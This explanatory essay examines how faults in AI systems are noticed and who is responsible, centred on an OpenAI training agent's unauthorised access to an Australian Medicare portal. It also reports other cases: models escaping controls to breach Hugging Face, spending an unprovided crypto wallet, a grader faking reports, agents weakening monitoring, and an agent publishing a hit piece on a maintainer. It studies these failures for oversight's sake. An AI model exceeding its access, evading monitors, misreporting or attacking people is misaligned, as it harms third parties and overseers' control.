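Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn after that. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated review and several kinds of test, and employees who used the product didn't catch it. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

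The new instruction had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction. It now plans to run broad tests on every such change, release risky changes gradually, and wait longer before completing those releases.

Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual ones. It says the fixes were made possible by users who sent in feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that the slow response was testing developers' loyalty, while Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open about the faults. The promise to test live systems continuously may have helped little here because the model itself was working normally and the faults were in the product built around it.

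OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after goblins had become even more common in GPT-5.4.

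The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality. In training it, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures, and these had spread to the model's other answers. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same tendency. This time employees noticed it as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

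A chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins is harmless. A habit of giving slightly worse medical advice would presumably have received more attention, but it would also be much harder to find, because no one could search for it by counting a word.

In March, X investigated racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August, the chatbot sent users nonsense, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Both sources are short AI-written summaries that don't settle whether xAI's monitoring team or Grok's users noticed the problems first.

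### What users are unlikely to report

Users, the people nearest to these chatbots, ended up doing much of the watching. The companies still had the duty to watch, and only they could undo a fault. They also deliberately asked for feedback, so although this looks a little like responsibility drift, it would be wrong to say that the work moved to users without anyone deciding it should.

Complaints are best at revealing faults that annoy people, like the excess alerts from Michigan's sepsis tool. The people at greatest risk from a sycophantic chatbot could well be the least likely to complain about it. GPT-4o's flattery annoyed many users, but someone whose anger it had endorsed may have been pleased with the conversation.

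OpenAI's most useful change was therefore probably to give its testers more authority. It has committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem even when the ratings look good and the only evidence is staff judgement. It has also added tests for sycophancy and said it might let volunteers try updates early and comment on them directly.

Releasing updates gradually, as Anthropic now plans to do for some changes, limits how many people a fault can reach. This would not have been enough for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had already given it to a small group of users, who liked it.

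## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally. It ran without all the safeguards of the company's public models, but it was using live, public websites. ChatGPT's users had complained within days when it began to flatter people, but this agent had not been released, so it had no customers to complain about it. The office of Australia's prime minister heard about the incident three months after it happened.

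The chain of handoffs in those three months is probably the best documented after any AI incident. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from these documents, and OpenAI gave its own account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

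### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI gives models in training research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and interpret public information. According to the OpenAI statement reproduced in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, this agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the answer, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

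The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). It ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says the agent did this to find the number it had been looking for, and that no individual patient's records were involved.

OpenAI later found activity on three other Australian sites, belonging to the Institute itself, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. These cases are less clear. The material from the Institute appears to have been public. OpenAI couldn't tell how much of what its agents retrieved from the Victorian site was meant to be accessible, because that depended on the department's policies.

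OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). An unsophisticated break-in should be easier to notice, which makes his description less reassuring.

### Ninety-two days

The delays below are calculated using Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have found it a little earlier, so the first delay could be shorter than stated and the second could be longer.

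| Period | Length | State of knowledge | Who held the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody has noticed | OpenAI, to watch its agent, and Services Australia, to watch its portal |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knows | OpenAI, to tell Services Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | OpenAI's email is unread | Services Australia, to read its inbox, and arguably OpenAI, to make sure someone had |
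| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia is checking the flaw | Its cybersecurity team |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia has confirmed the flaw | Services Australia, to tell the rest of the government |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper reports, gives the time between the access and the email as 84 days. It was 83 days in either country's time. The post's figure comes from using the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email.

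The unread email accounts for only a day and a half of the 92 days. Nearly 60 percent of the time passed before anyone knew there was something to report, and almost a third passed while only OpenAI knew.

### Nobody noticed in June

OpenAI could have stopped the agent while it was running, and Services Australia, which has a cybersecurity centre that operates around the clock, could have shut it out. Each had its own reason to look, but neither caught the agent. Services Australia seems to have learned of the access only from OpenAI's email.

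OpenAI has not said exactly what monitoring covered this agent in June. It has since "extended our misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic", according to a company report quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). *Misalignment* here means that a model does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted, and *reinforcement learning* is training by reward. The extension implies that some of this traffic was not monitored before.

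A similar case from the same month suggests another reason. An internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name, after getting around the site's access controls. A second AI model was examining the agent's work at the time, but mainly to grade its answers. It marked some correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

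A grader that misses a break-in and rewards the answer can be worse than having no watcher, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, including the break-in. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argued in September that graders may have rewarded cheating in this way before OpenAI's worst incident of the year. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown publicly that it caused the Medicare access. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading.

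The incident Bengio had in mind came to light in July. OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their intended controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They accessed a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls it the most severe incident of this kind that its models have caused.

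After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched what the tabled documents describe as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other organisations that its models had affected. At one second per run, a person would need almost 32 years to check a billion runs, so software must have done most of the searching. Given the number of runs, finding the Medicare access by mid-August was fairly quick. But OpenAI was searching only because its models had broken in somewhere else, and it's unclear when anyone would have found the Medicare access otherwise.

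### The finding waited inside OpenAI

From 12 August, OpenAI knew about a flaw in the portal but couldn't fix it, and Services Australia, which could, didn't know about it. On Piper Alpha, the people who knew about the missing valve were also not in contact with the people who controlled the pump, but only for a few hours.

The delay also left the portal exposed. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, has said that exploiting a security flaw used to take around two and a half years and now takes only about 10 hours with AI. OpenAI held on to its finding for about 70 times as long as those 10 hours. In those weeks, someone with worse intentions than the agent, which was looking for a number, could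 have found the flaw.

OpenAI says it had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and now thinks it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. Waiting has some merit, because a company that searches billions of runs will find many ambiguous cases, and an agency that receives many vague warnings may stop reading them. In Victoria, though, OpenAI could not settle whether its agents had done anything improper without knowing the department's policies, so it would have learned more by asking the department than by waiting.

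OpenAI spent a month preparing its notice to Services Australia, but the notice was still incomplete and was wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or keys. The five-paragraph email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. OpenAI's public statement less than three weeks later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia needed accurate information on this point because stolen credentials have to be replaced.

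OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, but it is unclear from published accounts who was supposed to tell Services Australia, or by when. In September OpenAI acknowledged that without a systematic approach its public disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A company without a procedure for telling the public may well have lacked one for telling victims, though the two tasks are different.

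Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident, Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian. The public record doesn't show whether Altman knew about the incident and chose not to raise it, or whether the finding had not reached the top of the company.

### An address instead of a person

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an inbox where Services Australia receives cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday.

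The email waited for 35 and a half hours, although a check at the same hour every day would have left no message waiting for more than 24. Thursday's check must have happened before the email arrived at 2:42 a.m., missed it, or not happened at all. The agency's cybersecurity centre had people on duty all night, but the email went to an inbox that nobody was watching.

The next steps were orderly but slow. The cybersecurity team began reviewing the report on Friday, and on Monday it started testing whether the flaw was real. That day the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability, and work to protect the portal was under way. Analysts at the centre worked on the report overnight, and the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September.

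Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email, which would be Saturday 19 September. For those last four days, two agencies knew, and either could have told the prime minister's office. Each may have assumed the other would, but a slow chain of approvals could also explain the delay.

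How OpenAI presented the incident may have contributed to the delay. Its email reported a "security vulnerability", as outside researchers do every week, and Services Australia handled it accordingly by checking whether the flaw was real. But the more important news in the email was that an AI company's own agent had already used the flaw. According to Marles, no government had received a report of such an incident before. Services Australia didn't need to finish testing its server before passing on that news.

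OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia and provide evidence. The agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email and a week after confirming the flaw, according to Bot Mutiny. A call to OpenAI could have established that the email was genuine and how far the agent had got. Some caution is reasonable with emails to a public inbox, since anyone can claim to write for OpenAI.

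OpenAI did use the channel that the agency had set up for reporting flaws. That would be enough for a stranger who had noticed a problem, but OpenAI's own agent had caused this one, and only OpenAI knew how serious it was. In the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues studied, the outgoing person stayed responsible until the briefing was over. By that standard, OpenAI stayed responsible until someone at Services Australia had understood the message and taken over. OpenAI could not confirm that just by emailing a shared inbox.

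### Apologies and criticism

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 23 September in a speech at the United Nations in New York. He had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*) and had complained about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

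OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September for the access and its response. Kwon flew to Sydney to repeat the apology in person on 6 October, after Altman declined to appear. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

After OpenAI apologized in writing, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But in November he again called the incident "completely unacceptable".

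Most of this criticism was fair, since OpenAI was responsible for the longest delays. But the government's own nine-day delay received less attention until Gallagher tabled the documents, which show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

Albanese's department ran a "rapid review" with several agencies, including Services Australia, which was therefore helping to review its own conduct. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Marles said the review had found the country's cyber defences to be strong. Outsiders can't check that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that an agent got into the portal without anyone having sent it to attack.

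### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. Most had happened in May or June, and the company had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. It added four of the cases that week, all from June, and had been unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. The model's written reasoning includes the question of whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out about the payment in September.

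The 54 days in the Medicare case were not unusual for a period in which OpenAI's agents could do things on the internet that nobody at the company would see for months. Sometimes outsiders saw these actions first. In early September, people outside OpenAI reported that its agents had been using a German wiki page as a message board, which the company had not yet disclosed. OpenAI then promised to publish rules for reporting such cases.

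The nineteen cases don't show how often the agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and in October was still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. A rising count could also mean better monitoring, and a company that had looked less carefully or published less would appear to have a cleaner record.

The same caution applies to Anthropic, which also appeared at the Sydney hearing. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had not uncovered any unauthorised access to Australian government websites by its models, and that it would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". This is useful, but it covers only one country's government sites. Unlike OpenAI's delay, which did happen, the prompt notification is a promise about a situation that Anthropic says it hasn't faced.

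### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This is probably the change most likely to have prevented the incident, because an agent without internet access can't break into a website, even if no one is watching it. The block won't help with released agents, which often need the internet to do their work. It also makes teaching a model to find information online harder, which was the purpose of the exercise.

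Kwon told the inquiry that the company has also added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). This gives the people who see the problem the power to act on it. In early September, before the Medicare incident became public, OpenAI had told Democrats in the US House of Representatives that it was building an automated shutdown (Constantin, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). An automated shutdown would be most useful at night or when an agent works too fast for a person to intervene, but it depends on software recognising the misbehaviour.

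That software can fail in its own ways. On 6 October an OpenAI model serving as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. Later that month OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring.

OpenAI has now made two sets of promises about sharing what it finds. Kwon said it would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Under the reporting rules OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and an employee who is overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

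The 12-day limit would probably not have applied to the Medicare case, because OpenAI allows itself longer for complex cases that involve third parties and can delay the details for security or legal reasons. If the limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish the case by 28 August, nearly two weeks before it sent its email. There are good grounds for the exceptions, since publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites others to use it. But they mean that OpenAI's voluntary promise of immediate notice matters more to someone in Services Australia's position than the publication deadlines, which are also voluntary.

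### What Australia plans

The Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large fines, and a law that would require developers to report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their models. It hopes to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that, for now, the review's recommendations only ask officials to consider a reporting rule, and they set no start date. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

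A reporting deadline would start when the company learns of an incident, so it could have removed most of the 29 days after OpenAI learned of this one, but none of the 54 days before. It might even give a careless company a reason not to look for incidents, much as Owens and colleagues suspect that some hospitals prefer not to know how their tools perform. The planned testing of models could help with the earlier period, but only if it covers models still in training. The agent that entered the portal was never meant for release, so a test done just before release would have missed it.

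A parliamentary committee has proposed the more direct step of placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. In August, such an expert at OpenAI would have been close to the information that Services Australia lacked, and would have had a duty to pass it on. That would work only if the security team told the expert what it had found and the expert knew whom to contact in the Australian government.

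A legal duty to report would not settle that last point by itself, because a company could meet its deadline with an email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox that staff check once a day. The government would also have to name a person to receive these reports at any hour and then tell everyone else.

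## Agents whose owners were not watching

Naming someone to receive reports, as Australia would need to do, doesn't guarantee that the person pays attention. An AI agent that one person runs privately is a good test of how much having an owner helps, because that person is clearly responsible for watching it. Many such agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that was still new in February 2026. It gives an AI model a memory, messaging accounts and scheduled tasks, so the agent can keep working when nobody is giving it instructions.

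### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the change. According to Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

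In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for refusing the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it. The maintainers later decided the gain in speed wasn't worth having anyway. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

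Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code, but he couldn't switch the agent off and didn't know who could. He published an appeal asking everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, apparently assuming that an owner might not know. The agent's comments didn't make clear who ran it. In one, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

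With another person's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from its public record on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack after the first eight. People don't work that long without a break, so the agent was probably running by itself. The record can't show whether someone had told it to retaliate.

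Nobody traced the owner, who came forward anonymously in mid-February.

### How closely the owner watched

The owner described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which also meant that none of them was well placed to notice a problem.

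The owner claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a partial copy of one of Shambaugh's posts, quotes more of the owner's statement. The owner had told the agent to blog about its work so the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

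So the agent was referring decisions to its owner, who was sending them back. The owner says that when the agent reported negative feedback, they only told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the owner hasn't explained why. Shambaugh suspects the owner was too interested in the experiment to end it.

The owner also didn't know exactly what instructions the agent was following. An OpenClaw agent has a file describing its personality, which both the owner and the agent can edit. This agent's file included "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a programming god. In a statement quoted on Hacker News, the owner couldn't say when some of the lines had appeared, and guessed that they had changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The file also included an instruction for the agent to tell the user if it changed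 anything, but this was a weak safeguard because the owner had asked not to be consulted.

All of this comes from an anonymous person with good reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh believes the agent wrote the attack without being told to, but outsiders can no longer check much of the story. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the owner deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. If the owner ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and closer watching would not have prevented it.

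Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the affair in an article that attributed quotes to him that an AI had made up. Readers knew whom to complain to. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. The agent's owner also apologised, but only after choosing to come forward, and never had to give a name.

### Agents of Chaos

The matplotlib agent had one owner and worked mostly among strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation on purpose. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines and gave them email accounts, file storage, the ability to run commands, and access to Discord, a group chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

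In the study, an agent's *owner* is the person who sets it up and can change its permissions. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model, and a *non-owner* is anyone else who talks to the agent.

In one case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so after she confirmed. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The owner had to reinstall Ash's email by hand.

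A careful system should ask before taking a drastic step, as Ash did, but Ash asked the person who wanted the step taken, not the person who would have to repair the damage. Approval is a safeguard only if the request goes to someone who has both the authority and a reason to refuse.

In another test, a non-owner told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. That is about 6,700 tokens a day, probably too few for anyone to question the bill. One agent also set up a background task with no end date to check for new messages. The researchers had arranged the exchange, so the nine days don't show how long an ordinary owner would take to notice it.

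They got the idea from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner was watching the agents but couldn't tell a runaway exchange from one that involved a person.

Owners could control their agents when they stepped in. Ash had spent more than an hour promising a researcher that it would leave a chat server, but one message from its owner immediately reversed this. Two other agents discussed a suspicious request, and one of them asked their owner how cautious to be. But Shapira and colleagues found that the agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand control to a person, so an owner who waits to be asked will miss some problems.

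The study lists five parties who might be at fault for the lost email setup: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developers of the agent software, and the provider of the model. It concludes that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable" under current designs. This is a fair description of blame, though it rests more on argument than on anything the researchers measured. The duty to watch is easier to assign, because only the owner could both review everything the agent had done and change its permissions, even if a badly designed model or a manipulative stranger caused the problem.

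Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure. The software was buggy, and the researchers had given the agents unusually free access to their machines. The agents also resisted several attempts to misuse them. The results show that an agent can act against its owner's interests without the owner knowing, but not how common this is.

### What Anthropic measured

There are better numbers for Anthropic's Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action by default, though users can let it run without asking. In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how people use these settings. The table shows the figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

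| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

New users here are people with fewer than 50 sessions, and the 40 percent figure is for people with about 750. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, CFA UK's repost of Anthropic's summary, reports that the longest stretches of work without a stop also grew over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

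Anthropic thinks that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users who check each action before it happens have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

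The alternative is that people gradually stop paying attention. The rise in automatic approval fits this, while the rise in interruptions seems to count against it. But a longer step gives the user more time to interrupt. Suppose that new and experienced users are equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, and that an experienced user's steps last t times as long. The share of steps interrupted would then be

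1 − 0.95^t

which reaches 9 percent when t is about 1.84. If steps last 84 percent longer for experienced users, the whole increase could come from the length of the steps, with no increase in watchfulness. The published figures don't show whether they do.

It's also unclear how much individual people change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by the Greek Courier, cautions that part of the shift may be users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

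People also cite two other figures as evidence that approval has become meaningless. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97 percent for single commands. Both attribute their data to Anthropic, and the figures may differ because they count different requests.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If 3 percent of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent, but so does one who rejects 3 percent at random and catches almost none of the harmful ones. Anthropic could tell the two reviewers apart only if it knew which requests should have been refused.

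### Whether oversight wears people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that attention is fading. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". First, people who supervise an agent must follow its plan, tools and output while doing their own work, and the agent produces all this faster than they can read it. They begin to approve requests without looking closely, a habit called *approval fatigue*. Second, people who leave a task to software for long enough get worse at it, which makes them less able to spot the software's mistakes.

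Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. The idea is plausible because GPT-4o's flattery arose partly in this way, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in agents.

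Approval fatigue is the better supported of the two steps. It fits older research on automation complacency, and developers who use coding agents describe it. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It also mostly concerns people who have stopped doing a task, which is different from overseeing it, since people can lose a skill they no longer use without ever overseeing an agent.

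This distinction affects the remedy. If people lose skill because they no longer practise, they need to do some of the work without AI. If approving requests exhausts them, they need breaks and rotation to other tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these, which is sensible while nobody knows which cause matters more.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and Anthropic's experienced users may be adapting. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and present it for review all at once. Someone who has stopped approving every command but carefully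 reads the finished code is reviewing the agent's work in almost exactly this way.

The number of approvals people skip therefore doesn't show which of the two readings is right. A company could find out by slipping harmless but plainly wrong actions into the work of new and experienced users and counting how many each group caught. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and also recommend checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that employers could misuse the results to measure job performance, which might make people less willing to take part.

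No one has run such a test yet, but both readings are probably partly right. Experienced users probably step in when an agent does something visibly wrong, much as ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery. They are less likely to catch an action that looks normal, and with fewer approvals they have fewer chances to look. Whether owners step in also depends on when they think they need to. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, knew about the complaints and let the agent carry on.

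### Agents left running at work

Employees can now build agents without writing code, and some companies have thousands of them. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. Nearly all wanted a register showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

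Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and stands to gain from such demand. Their study records what specialists fear and doesn't count the agents that have lost their owners. Still, a company can't check whether an agent has an owner if it doesn't know the agent exists.

A workplace agent usually runs with its creator's permissions. If the creator leaves the company and the IT department closes the account, the agent will often stop, and somebody will notice that its work isn't getting done. It may be worse if the creator moves to another department, because the account stays open and the agent keeps running with the permissions of a person who has stopped thinking about it. One interviewee in healthcare pointed out that a colleague with no right to see patient records could reach them through an agent built by someone who has that right. An abandoned agent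 can continue to provide that access for years.

Some *identity systems*, the software that manages a company's accounts and permissions, now require a human sponsor for every agent. When the sponsor leaves, the system passes the duty to the sponsor's manager. This is the opposite of responsibility drift, because somebody has decided in advance who takes over, and the duty goes to a manager who may never have used the agent rather than to the colleague who uses it every day.

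No published study appears to test whether the sponsor rule works. It should at least ensure that every registered agent has a current employee's name beside it, which is useful when something goes wrong, but that employee may not have time to watch the agent. Suppose that a manager has 12 staff who each sponsor five agents, and three of them leave in a year. The manager inherits 15 agents. Watching each for half an hour a week would take seven and a half hours, nearly a whole working day.

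An automatic transfer can also hide the fact that nobody is taking responsibility for an agent. An auditor would notice an empty space in the register, but a manager's name there looks fine even if the manager never opened the notification. The company could instead pause the agent until its new sponsor has accepted it and written down what needs checking. Pausing would be annoying, and unsafe for an agent that other work depends on, so some agents would need a temporary sponsor who already knows them.

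At the furniture shop, a sponsor rule would have moved the refund agent from the engineer to her manager in March. The manager would have learned that the agent existed and was now their responsibility, but not that the engineer had been reading its decisions on Fridays. A company could test the rule by planting a harmless fault in some agents soon after their sponsors change and recording who notices and how long it takes.

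A sponsor rule also applies only inside the company that adopts it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents governed by a single organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. One organisation can control everything by itself only in the first setting. Reid and colleagues find that nobody is currently in a position to act on some of the risks on the open internet.

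The agent MJ Rathbun worked on the open internet and would not have appeared in any employer's register. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, and that require websites to enforce this. Such rules could have let him contact the owner on the first day. It's less certain that the owner would have stopped the agent, since they had six days to do so and didn't.

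## Rules that name who must watch, in banking, EU law and AI companies

American banks kept registers of their models, with people's names in them, long before anyone proposed a register of AI agents. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, sets out who should answer for a model, who should check it and who can stop it. A *model* here is any method that uses statistics, economics or mathematics to turn data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower won't repay. *Model risk* is the danger of acting on a wrong or misused estimate.

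### Model owners and their challengers

Suppose a bank's credit card department uses a model to decide whom to lend to. Under the 2011 guidance, the head of cards would probably be the *model owner*, who is accountable for the model's use and performance. The owner must report any new or changed model and give its validators the information they need. The validators, who should be largely independent of the card department, compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later do. If the model predicted that 3 percent of borrowers would default and 5 percent did, the bank's risk-control staff can restrict its use, for instance to small loans, until someone fixes it. Internal auditors check that the owner and the control staff have done their jobs and that the bank's inventory of models is complete. The board of directors is ultimately responsible.

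All these people watch the same model, but each has a different job. That should reduce the loafing that the Berlin experiments found when two people shared one task.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's guiding principle is *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from informed, objective people who can get the model changed. They say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off seem to have had the competence but too little influence.

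The guidance also gives a good reason not to leave the challenge to a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A card department whose bonuses depend on lending has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people. ChatGPT users who enjoyed the flattery probably had little reason to complain either.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to test the model for its own use and monitor it against the bank's own results. If hospitals had followed this banking guidance, each of Epic's customers would have checked the sepsis tool's alerts against its own patients' outcomes, without waiting for the Michigan study.

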